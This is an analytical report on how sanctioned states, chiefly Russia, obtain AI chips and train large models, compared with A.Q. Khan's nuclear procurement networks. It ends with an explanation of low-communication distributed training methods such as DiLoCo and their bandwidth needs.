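Nvidia suspended sales to Russia in March 2022, and the following month the United States froze Sber's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with the bank. The supercomputers kept working, but their owners lost the manufacturer's support. The Russian business newspaper Kommersant points out that without this support, a fault can mean replacing a whole machine, so an operator has to buy spares or risk losing part of its capacity.

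### Imports since 2022

Since 2022 Russia has let companies import many foreign goods without the maker's permission, a practice Russians call parallel import. The largest documented shipments of AI chips came through India. *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), a Bloomberg investigation, used trade data to show that the pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024. The investigation found specifications for 998 of them, all with H100s. This server model normally holds eight chips, so those 998 servers contained nearly 8,000 H100s. Together these chips have more than five times the computing power that Sber and Yandex had in their supercomputers before the sanctions.

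Tom's Hardware reports that the buyers were two Russian companies, Main Chain Ltd. and I.S LLC. It is unclear who ended up with the servers. The Decoder values the shipments at $300 million, or $270,000 a server. An eight-H100 server cost about that much elsewhere, so the buyers seem to have paid little extra to get around the sanctions, unless the declared value was lower than the real price.

This route required less concealment than the schemes that supplied China. India considers the exports legal, so Shreya could name Russia as the destination in its customs papers. The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya at the end of October 2024, days after Bloomberg's report. No criminal charges over the shipments are publicly known.

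The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers the Russian market as a whole rather than particular shipments. An executive at the server maker Yadro estimated that Russian customers spent about 60 billion roubles (roughly $700 million) on AI servers in 2025, according to the Russian technology news report *В России за год продано серверов для ИИ на 60 миллиардов* (CNews, 2026). Fplus, another server maker, put the figure at 30 to 40 billion roubles. At the price of the Indian shipments, even the higher amount would buy only about 21,000 H100s. Some of these servers carry Russian brands, but all use foreign AI chips.

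The Russian IT company T1 found the equivalent of more than 10,000 A100s in use in commercial data centres and about 8,000 on companies' own premises, according to CNews' *«Т1»: Вычислительной инфраструктурой для ИИ обеспечена только каждая десятая организация* (2026). Together these come to about 5,700 H100-equivalents, less than the Indian shipments alone. T1 worked from public data and official statistics on companies' technology spending, so it may have missed military laboratories and owners who prefer not to report their servers. Some of the Indian servers may also have since left Russia.

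Supply seems to have tightened in 2026. CNews' *Российский бизнес ищет новые каналы поставок GPU-серверов* (2026) reports that parallel imports of AI servers, once in the thousands, have fallen sharply. They have not stopped, since Russian server makers were offering machines with H200s in December, according to CNews. CNews also reports that in October a government working group proposed letting state systems and critical infrastructure use foreign AI chips, because there are no Russian ones.

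### What Sber and Yandex have trained

In November 2023, Sber announced a 29-billion-parameter version of GigaChat, its main family of models. According to the Russian news agency Regnum, Sber said that training this version took almost six times as much computing as training the 13-billion-parameter ruGPT-3 had in 2021.

Two years later Sber released GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, which has 702 billion parameters and uses 36 billion of them for each token. Sber was still training it at the time, according to *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (Hipolito, 2025). The next major version, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, came out in July 2026 and is smaller, with 432 billion parameters, 28 billion of them used for each token.

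Sber presented GigaChat 4 and a compact model, GigaChat 4 37B, in November 2026, according to Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026). An earlier Vedomosti article called GigaChat 4 the largest Russian language model, which would put it above 702 billion parameters. Outlook Business' *Sber Unveils Next generation Of GigaChat 4, Models Capable Of Operating Autonomously* reports that anyone can download GigaChat 4 and use it commercially.

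Sber says it trained GigaChat 3 from scratch rather than from a foreign model's parameters. Sber's code page, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3 inspired the design. AI models wrote about 5.5 trillion tokens of the training text. Sber does not name those models, so GigaChat 3 may have learned from text written by foreign ones.

Yandex released YaLM 100B, a model with 100 billion parameters, in June 2022 and reported training it for 65 days on 800 A100s. It has published less about its later YandexGPT models. It released YandexGPT 5 Lite, with 8 billion parameters, in 2025 and said it had trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens. Yandex said it had started training the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro from the parameters of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the competing GigaChat team, says the YandexGPT models lack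 transparency about their design and training.

### How many chips the training runs needed

The table applies the six-FLOP rule to each model's active parameters and again assumes 40% utilisation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat-A3B | 3.3 billion | 9.5 trillion | 1.9e23 | 60 |
| GigaChat 3 Lightning | 1.8 billion | 20 trillion | 2.2e23 | 70 |
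| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2e23 | 230 |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 28 billion | not disclosed; 14 trillion assumed | 2.4e24 | 760 |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0e24 | 980 |

The token counts for two of the GigaChat 3 models come from third parties rather than Sber. The figure for Ultra is from SourceForge's software directory entry, *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, and the one for Lightning is from immers.cloud, a server rental company. Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on a larger dataset than before, according to IT Brief UK, so its true total may be higher than the table assumes.

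The real runs may also have been less efficient than 40% utilisation implies. The GigaChat team reports that training the smallest full GigaChat model it describes, GigaChat-A3B, emitted 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure for Russian electricity, that is about 630,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to power roughly 240 H100s and their cooling for 90 days. The table gives a quarter as many H100s. The team may have used older chips or included failed runs in its emissions total.

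Even so, a buyer with a few thousand H100s could have trained GigaChat 3 Ultra. The training took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's, and the H100s from India could have done it in 11 days if one owner had them all at a single site. The 792 A100s in Christofari Neo would have needed almost a year. Matching the compute used for Grok 4 would have taken the H100s from India about five years.

Two details suggest that Sber has newer hardware than its 2021 supercomputer. The company says it trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely in FP8, an 8-bit number format that the H100 supports in hardware but the V100 and A100 do not. The GigaChat team also listed 32 H100s as the hardware for one of its entries on the Russian benchmark MERA. Nvidia began shipping H100s months after it suspended sales to Russia, so Sber must have obtained or rented them despite the sanctions. Thirty-two chips are enough to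 run the model but far too few to train it, and the benchmark entry does not show where they were.

### Adapting open models

A laboratory with few chips can start from a model that someone else has trained and made public. Training Qwen2.5-32B on another 100 billion tokens of Russian text, for example, would take about 1.9e22 FLOP (6 × 32 billion × 100 billion), which six H100s could supply in 90 days. Training the same model from scratch on 18 trillion tokens, the most Alibaba used for any Qwen2.5 model, would take about 1,100 H100s for the same period.

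Several Russian groups have adapted foreign open models. The GigaChat team lists T-pro, RuadaptQwen and Zero-Mistral, which are based on Qwen or on Mistral, a French model family. In the team's own results on the MERA benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter version of RuadaptQwen scored 0.536, against 0.512 for Sber's GigaChat-A3B, although GigaChat-A3B has fewer active parameters and needs less compute to run. DeepSeek-V3, without any Russian adaptation, scored 0.677, slightly more than the 0.670 of GigaChat 2 MAX, Sber's best model at the time.

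Training from scratch has advantages over adapting an existing model. Sber designed its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that Russian words take fewer tokens. It also gains experience that it would need if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Those companies can't take back models that Russian users have already downloaded, but adaptation leaves Russia dependent on others for each new generation. Without much more computing power, adapting a model is unlikely to produce one far ahead of the original.

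### How good are the models?

In Sber's own tests, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model roughly seven months older, with an average score of 60.1 against 61.0. GigaChat did much worse on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, scoring 13.5 against DeepSeek's 29.2.

In ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives*, Sber reports that GigaChat 4 scored 86 in Russian conversation, against 82 for Qwen 3.5, and tied with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for first place in general tasks. The comparison leaves out the leading American models.

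Independent evidence of the quality of Russian models is scarce. The MERA benchmark is public, but the GigaChat team submitted its own results, and Alena Fenogenova, the lead author of the MERA paper, also worked on GigaChat. No outside evaluation of GigaChat 4 is publicly known. Russian customers' choices are perhaps more informative. Kommersant reports that use of foreign language models on the main Russian cloud platforms grew several times over in 2026, and that customers mostly chose Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Price may explain some of this growth, but the growth suggests that Russian models are not clearly better even in their home market.

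### What limits Russia?

Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, blames a lack of computing power for Russian models lagging behind foreign ones. Kommersant quotes him as saying that they are about six months behind Chinese models, which he thinks are another six months behind American ones. He said that Chinese companies face practically no limits on capacity, which is hard to reconcile with their rush to rent chips abroad. Gref also has an interest in blaming hardware rather than his own laboratory. But in a Kommersant article on cloud demand, a source in the Russian IT industry also said that powerful chips for training large models were scarce, though weaker ones were plentiful.

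Money is not the main obstacle to training a model like GigaChat 4. Experts told Vedomosti that the model cost 4 to 6 billion roubles (roughly $50 million to $75 million) to develop, while Sber made a profit of about 1.6 trillion roubles in 2024. Money would matter much more for a frontier model. The 160,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would cost about $5.4 billion at the price of the Indian shipments, nearly eight times the higher estimate of Russia's spending on AI servers in 2025.

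Electricity also becomes a problem only for much larger training runs. A thousand H100s need little more than a megawatt. The Russian online retailer Wildberries plans to have 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, enough for roughly 16,000 H100s. A cluster of 160,000 would need about 200 megawatts.

It is harder to judge whether Russia lacks skilled people. Many programmers left the country in 2022, but GigaChat's developers have designed and trained very large models since then. The GigaChat paper credits just over 30 people, only three of them for running the pre-training. A small team can evidently build such models, though frontier laboratories employ far more researchers and can run many more experiments.

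### Renting abroad and working with China

There is no public evidence that Sber or Yandex has trained a large model on chips rented outside Russia. Foreign providers risk American penalties if they deal with Sber. But a shell company could hide the customer, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out renting.

Vladimir Putin told the government and Sber to work with China on AI around the start of 2025, and a Sber executive said soon afterwards that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists. No known joint project involves training a model or sharing chips. T1 mentions Russian companies combining American and Chinese AI chips, but it warns that companies switching to new suppliers' chips practically have to rewrite their models' code.

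No evidence has emerged that Russian laboratories have trained a model across several data centres. Yandex had a reason to try, because its supercomputers are split between two sites. According to Yandex, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov are in Sasovo, and Galushkin is about 200 kilometres away in Vladimir. But YaLM 100B needed only 800 A100s, about half of those in Chervonenkis. A training run the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra's would also fit in one data centre with at least a thousand H100s.

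### Iran and North Korea

Far less is documented about Iran and North Korea, and no public record shows either country training a large language model from scratch or owning a cluster big enough to do so. Iranian researchers have instead adapted foreign models. A team at the University of Tehran built PersianMind by further training Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Persian text, which takes very few chips. North Korean scientists have published machine learning research, but it contains little information about their hardware. Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that hackers linked to both states had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research and writing phishing messages, which requires no advanced chips of their own.

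## What do nuclear procurement networks show about buying through front companies?

States used front companies to get around export controls long before AI chips existed. The best-documented example is Libya's attempt to buy a uranium enrichment plant from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme. Libya renounced nuclear weapons in December 2003 and let inspectors examine what it had bought. The public record therefore covers both what Libya ordered and what it received, and no comparable record exists for smuggled chips.

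Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through groups of centrifuges called cascades. The spinning rotor is among the hardest parts to make.

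### What Libya ordered and received

Khan began building his network in the 1970s to buy equipment for Pakistan. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) describes how he and his associates later used the network to sell enrichment technology and weapon designs to other countries.

Khan first offered centrifuges to Libya in January 1984, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Libya declined because it lacked the necessary skills and industry. It received some designs and parts in 1991, but a UN embargo the next year disrupted the deal, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

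Libya tried again in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges of an old Pakistani type, which it called the L-1, and parts for 200 more. It did not successfully test a machine until October 2000. Libyan technicians then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had not completed any of them by April 2002.

The largest order was for the L-2, a newer centrifuge. Libya received two in September 2000 and then ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. Each L-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the network had to supply about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have produced about 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for more than ten bombs.

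The table combines their findings with the IAEA's. These include an earlier IAEA description of the L-2 parts as "mainly casings", quoted by the Acronym Institute.

| Item | Ordered or discussed | Received by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | 20 assembled, parts for 200 more | 20 assembled, parts for 200 more |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | 2 samples, plus many parts, mainly casings, but no rotors |
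| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes discussed | about 2 tonnes |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | a complete workshop | most of the machine tools and furnaces |
| Nuclear weapon design | instructions and drawings | 95–97% of the drawings |

One of the two L-2 samples was unusable for enrichment because it had no coating to protect it from the corrosive gas. More than eight years after renewing contact with Khan, Libya had not enriched any uranium.

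### The Malaysian factory and the BBC China

Khan's network chose a different workshop for each kind of centrifuge part, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, so it did not need a company that could build a whole centrifuge. The IAEA lists 13 countries where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for Libya, including Germany, Switzerland, Turkey, South Africa and Malaysia.

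The Malaysian supplier was Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a firm with about 30 permanent staff. The Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004) describes how B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, approached the firm in 2001 with an order supposedly for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, made 14 types of component, and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

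The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. That may be true, but the case was politically awkward because the prime minister's son was the company's majority shareholder (Taipei Times, 2004). The police also wrote that the aluminium was not a controlled material, but invoices in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* show that some of it was high-strength tube of a kind listed on nuclear-related control lists.

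On 4 October 2003 the BBC China, a German-owned ship sailing from Dubai to Tripoli, made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in Italy, where US and Italian authorities removed five containers. The shipowner's managing director told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that the cargo was labelled "building materials". Police counted 25,442 SCOPE parts, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needed one casing, the casings were enough for 22% of Libya's order, but all the parts together were only about 2.5% of the million required.

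The search missed parts made in Turkey that were also on the ship. Tahir told police that he sent another consignment of electrical equipment through Dubai two weeks later and that it reached Libya.

The seizure led to a raid in Johannesburg, where investigators found piping and other process equipment for 1,000 centrifuges. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year. Albright and Hinderstein's figures imply about 25 kilograms a year, closer to enough for one bomb.

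Intelligence agencies found the shipment because they had informants inside the network, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Ordinary export checks would probably not have stopped it. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts could not confirm that they were for a centrifuge, and Malaysian law did not control the parts anyway.

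The CIA believed Libya paid $100 million for its unfinished plant, while the Libyans told the agency they thought the price was $200 million. SCOPE's contract was worth $3.4 million, or about 2% to 3% of the total. RUSI notes that some of the equipment was of poor quality and that much of it was barely unpacked, partly because Libya lacked the expertise to use it.

It is unclear whether export controls kept the rotors from reaching Libya. A US official quoted by the Arms Control Association offered three explanations for missing centrifuge components: the suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or someone else had them.

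### Iraq and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concentrated on buying machinery so that it could make centrifuges itself. In 1987 it acquired part of H+H Metalform, a German company whose machines formed the thin-walled tubes needed for rotors. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes the firm as a supplier of equipment, components and expertise. By late 1988 Iraq had detailed designs for many parts and a guide to key suppliers, according to *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s* (Albright 2002).

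Iraq then moved quickly, signing most of the important contracts for Al Furat, a factory meant to produce thousands of centrifuges, between the end of 1988 and mid-1989. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Table List of Key Contracts or Orders for the Al Furat* dates six of them, for special steel, aluminium and several machines, to a 12-day period in January 1989.

Iraq could make some of its purchases openly. The US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to the country from 1985 to 1990, mostly products with both civilian and military uses, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction*. Iraq also used real state organisations as fronts. For example, its oil-refining body handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme, according to the United Nations (2005).

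The war halted the project before Al Furat could produce centrifuges in quantity, and UN inspectors then entered the country. After General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected in 1995, Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. The inspectors had missed these materials for four years, despite having unusually broad powers.

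Iran took longer but got much further. According to openDemocracy, it paid Khan's network about $3 million for centrifuge designs in 1987 and then struggled to buy the parts on its own. In 1994 or 1995, Tahir arranged for two containers of used Pakistani centrifuges to go to Iran. He told police that an Iranian paid for them with about $3 million in cash, carried in two briefcases.

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors who saw the centrifuges there the following February recognised a modified Dutch design. This was almost 16 years after Iran's first purchase. By then Iran had also built its own procurement network, which Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Nuclear Black Markets*, judged to be at least as large as Khan's. Fitzpatrick was presenting to Congress the findings of a dossier he had edited for the International Institute for Strategic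 Studies.

A few sample centrifuges and a set of designs were enough for Iran to start an industry. North Korea seems to have done something similar. RUSI reports that the country received about two dozen centrifuges from Khan around 2000 and appeared to have some 2,000 running a decade later.

### How governments responded

Many of Khan's suppliers made goods that were not on any control list. Governments can cover such goods with catch-all controls, which require a licence for any product, even an unlisted one, if the exporter knows that it may be for a weapons programme. Many countries already had these controls by May 2004, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that coordinate their nuclear export policies, agreed that all members should adopt them.

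A catch-all rule does little if a front company has deceived the exporter. It would not have stopped SCOPE if SCOPE's managers really believed they were making oil-industry parts. Fitzpatrick also found that too many countries exempted goods in transit or in free-trade zones, which left the route through Dubai open. For advanced AI chips, the US can rely less on catch-all controls because its rules list the chips. But the exporter's knowledge still matters when the declared buyer is a front company in a country to which the chips can be exported without a licence.

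UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in April 2004, requires every country to have effective export controls and to make it a crime to help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Three years later Fitzpatrick called the follow-through "feeble, to the point of negligence", and noted that nobody was responsible for checking compliance. No equivalent resolution covers AI chips, so a country such as India can treat exporting them to Russia as legal even though the US forbids it.

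Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003, countries cooperate to stop suspicious shipments. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with the BBC China seizure, but the missed Turkish parts show how much such operations depend on good intelligence. The initiative had no dedicated funding, and Fitzpatrick warned that it needed stronger legal authority to stop ships on the high seas.

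Manufacturers can sometimes spot a front company early because it has to contact them to place an order. The IAEA therefore asked companies to share suspicious enquiries voluntarily. One fax might look harmless, but analysts could compare it with others and find a pattern. Some governments were reluctant to let their companies take part because the IAEA would not share its own information in return.

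Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also tell each other when they refuse an export licence, and the others must then refuse to sell the same item to that buyer. A similar system could help chip sellers if it also named the people behind each order, because the defendant in the Thai case allegedly tried again under a second company's name.

In *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker argue that governments rely too much on last-minute seizures and should put more effort into trade controls and vigilance by companies. Prosecution was a weak deterrent. Only a handful of the roughly 40 people publicly identified as Khan's associates were in prison by 2007.

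These reforms may have made it harder to run another network like Khan's, and RUSI knows of none on that scale since. But they did not stop Iran or North Korea from buying technology for themselves.

### Are AI chips like centrifuge parts?

CNAS (2023) called the Iranian and North Korean programmes a "direct analogy" for AI chips and predicted that China would turn to larger, more organised smuggling. The alleged Super Micro scheme is consistent with that prediction. Hochberg and Gomez (2024) compare today's AI models to nuclear weapons in the 1950s and argue for tighter hardware controls. Gomez runs a chip company, so he has a commercial interest in those controls.

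AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI, arguing that governments can restrict nuclear weapons because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, whereas AI has no equally controllable ingredient. It acknowledges that only a few companies can make advanced chips, but predicts this will be temporary and notes that smugglers already get around the controls.

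Enriched uranium is scarce because the equipment to make it is hard to get. Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981 but had no plant to enrich it. It therefore makes more sense to compare chips with centrifuges than with uranium.

Chips are much easier to accumulate than centrifuge parts. The 160,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training in 90 days would fit in 20,000 servers. Libya's centrifuge plant needed about a million parts of 100 different kinds, and lacking just one kind could make the rest useless. Libya had plenty of casings but could not assemble an L-2 centrifuge without rotors. A chip buyer that receives a fifth of its order can use those chips if it also has power and network equipment.

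A.Q. Khan's associates had to find a workshop to make centrifuge parts, give it drawings and invent a reason for the order. Chips are finished commercial products, so a front company can order servers containing them like any other customer. But customs officers can identify a chip more easily than an aluminium tube, unless someone has changed the label.

Black-market prices suggest, though, that chips are not easy to get in large numbers. Khan said in 1999 that his front companies charged commissions of 15% to 25%, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. A smuggled B300 server in China reportedly sells for nearly five times the price elsewhere. Heavy demand for AI chips probably explains much of the difference.

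The greatest advantage chip controls have over nuclear ones is that few companies make the chips. If one workshop stopped making centrifuge parts, Khan's network could look for another in a different country. A buyer of AI chips cannot replace Nvidia or TSMC so easily. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models in one year on American hardware. Iran built copies of centrifuges from a sample, but copying an H100 would require an advanced chip factory. The advantage shrinks once chips pass to resellers whose customers Nvidia does not know.

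Stockpiled chips also become outdated faster than centrifuges. Iran could build a programme on centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted, but Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, has about 26 times the total processing performance of its V100 from 2017. A buyer who took eight years to assemble a cluster, as long as Libya spent on its unfinished plant, would have many chips that were hardly worth the electricity to run them. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even an old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI model depends more on how good it is. Old chips would still be a concern if a model of a certain ability were dangerous no matter how much better the best models had become.

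Libya's failure to use its equipment is a poor guide to China, whose companies already train large models. The Soviet Union may be a better comparison. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the Western system of export controls on the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union got around the controls through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries, and the article argues that lack of access to key technologies was not why the country fell behind. If so, the volume of smuggled goods is a weak measure of whether the controls achieved their wider aim.

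The greatest difference between centrifuges and AI chips is how easily a state can spread them across sites. The machines in a cascade have to share pipes, but a state can put cascades in different places and combine the uranium afterwards. Ten halls with 1,000 L-2s each would produce roughly the same 250 kilograms a year as one hall with 10,000. Ten data centres that train separately would produce ten smaller models, which the state can't simply combine into one large model.

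However, data centres could share one training run over a network, even across a border, without moving any chips. The value of chips scattered across several sites therefore depends on how much data the sites must exchange, and how often.

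## How can one model be trained across distant sites with little communication?

In ordinary training, chips average their gradients at every step, so a run split between two cities needs an extremely fast connection. Sites can exchange far less data if each takes many steps on its own before they merge their results. Researchers first used this idea, known as federated learning, in 2017 to train models across mobile phones. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted it to language models in *DiLoCo* (2023).

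### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, repeats the same round until training ends:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. A second optimiser uses the average to update the shared parameters, which every site then copies.

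An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the parameters. Within each site, DiLoCo uses AdamW, the standard choice for language models. The second, or outer, optimiser treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and applies Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account. In its usual form, the update is:

Δ(t) = (1/k) × the sum over all sites i of [θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)]

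v(t) = μ × v(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − η × [Δ(t) + μ × v(t)]

- t is the number of the round, and k is the number of sites.
- θ(t−1) is the shared set of parameters at the start of the round, and θ(t) is the updated set.
- θᵢ(t) is the set that site i reaches after its H steps.
- Δ(t) is the average difference.
- v(t) is the momentum, a running total of past differences that starts at zero.
- μ is the share of the old total that carries over to the next round.
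- η is the outer learning rate, which scales the update.

Douillard and colleagues used η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and four sites move it to 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. The differences are 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, with an average of 0.09. In the first round v is also 0.09, so the update is 0.7 × (0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09), or about 0.12. The new shared value is 0.88, which is further from the starting value than the sites' average of 0.91. In later rounds, momentum moves a parameter faster if the sites keep moving it in the same direction.

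The sites have to merge their copies of the model regularly because copies that train alone for long drift apart. But quality falls slowly as H, the number of training steps between merges, rises. In tests on a model with 150 million parameters, merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only 2.9% worse. Most of the experiments used H = 500.

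### How much bandwidth does it need?

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, and so does one site's set of differences. Four sites can average their differences efficiently by forming a ring and each cutting its 200 GB into four pieces of 50 GB. Each site passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the piece on. After three transfers, each site holds the finished total for one piece. Three more transfers give every site all four totals, so each site sends 6 × 50 = 300 GB and receives the same amount.

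If one training step takes ten seconds, exchanging 300 GB at every step would require 240 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in each direction. Exchanging every 100 steps (H = 100), or every 1,000 seconds, lowers the average to 2.4 Gbit/s. Cutting each value from 16 bits to 4 lowers it to 0.6 Gbit/s. Raising H to 500 as well would lower it to 0.12 Gbit/s, which many home internet connections could handle.

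These figures depend on how fast the sites compute. At 40% utilisation, 100 H100s could train this model on about 660,000 tokens in a ten-second step. With 200 H100s and the same batch size, a step would take five seconds, so the required bandwidth would double.

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, in which three clusters train a 100-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and 32-bit values. The clusters would need to transfer 533 GB after every 500 steps, which is about eight minutes of computing. Each transfer would take almost 1.2 hours on a 1 Gbit/s line. Several of the researchers work for a software subsidiary of China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecoms company.

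### Sending parts of the model while training continues

The average of 2.4 Gbit/s understates the bandwidth plain DiLoCo needs, because the sites stop training while they exchange data. On a 2.4 Gbit/s line, they would compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for another 1,000. Even on a 10 Gbit/s line, the chips would be idle about 19% of the time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes three changes. First, the sites exchange the model in parts. A 100-billion-parameter model with 108 layers is split into 36 parts of three layers each. Each part still goes about 100 steps between exchanges, but the sites send the parts at different times, which replaces one large burst of traffic with a fairly steady flow.

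Second, the sites keep training while part of the model is in transit. When the merged version arrives, each site blends it with its own newer version, for example by averaging the two. The merged values are slightly out of date, but in tests a delay of up to ten steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2%. The team recommends a limit of five steps, because longer delays save little extra time.

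Third, each site sends its differences as 4-bit numbers, which record only the sign and a rough size. The receiving sites add them at 32-bit precision, so rounding errors do not build up during the addition. The 0.6 Gbit/s figure may not hold, because it assumes that partial sums also travel around the ring in 4 bits. If each of the four sites sent its 4-bit differences directly to the other three, the average would be 1.2 Gbit/s.

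The table gives the bandwidth needed to keep chips busy 95% of the time in the team's simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, with 4.9-second steps and H = 100.

| Method | Bandwidth needed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 391 |
| Plain DiLoCo | 49 |
| Model sent in parts | 11 |
| Parts sent while training continues | 5.2 |
| The same with 4-bit values | 1.1 |

The simulation covers only the links between data centres and assumes that everything inside them works smoothly. DeepSeek-V3 requires about 4 Gbit/s in the simulation. That is high for a model that uses only 37 billion parameters per token, because the sites have to exchange all 671 billion.

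The three changes seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the second change but not the first broke down after about 500 steps with one group of settings and 900 with another. The paper's explanation is that training can tolerate having a few layers replaced with out-of-date values, but not the whole model.

Qi and colleagues allow a longer delay and compress more heavily. Each exchange has an entire round to finish, and the sites apply the result one round late. The sites use 4-bit values and also approximate each large table of differences by the product of two much smaller tables, which reduces the data they send. The team calls the effect on quality negligible, but its 107-billion-parameter model finished with a loss (prediction error) of 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training. Without the compression the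 loss was 4.02, so compression raised the loss more than the delay did.

### Slow and missing sites

Plain DiLoCo also makes every site wait for the slowest. Each site can use a different type of chip, but the waiting would be a problem for an owner with H100s in one city and A100s in another. The simplest remedy is to give slower sites less text per step.

Short interruptions do little harm. In the 2023 experiments, Douillard and colleagues randomly discarded half of the updates that sites tried to send, and a site that missed an exchange continued training from its own parameters. Perplexity was only 2.1% worse than with perfect communication, even though each site trained on a different kind of text.

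Asynchronous methods remove the waiting by letting each site send updates when it is ready. Researchers first combined this approach with DiLoCo in 2024, and a 2025 version reduced the traffic between regions. But a slow site's update may be stale. If the site starts from version 10 of the model and finishes when the others have reached version 14, its update was calculated for version 10 but is applied to version 14. *HeLoCo* (2026) finds that parts of a stale update can point in the opposite direction to the current one and make training unstable. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) proposes an outer optimiser that accounts for each update's age.

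*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the most complete public system of this kind, developed by Google. A central program running on ordinary processors collects parts of the model from separate groups of chips. It can proceed once a minimum number of groups, which can be as low as one, have sent their parts. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for more.

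The program also weights each group's contribution by the total amount of text it processed multiplied by its average amount per step. A group that completes half as many steps of the same size therefore counts half as much, while a group that completes the same number of steps with half as much text in each counts a quarter as much.

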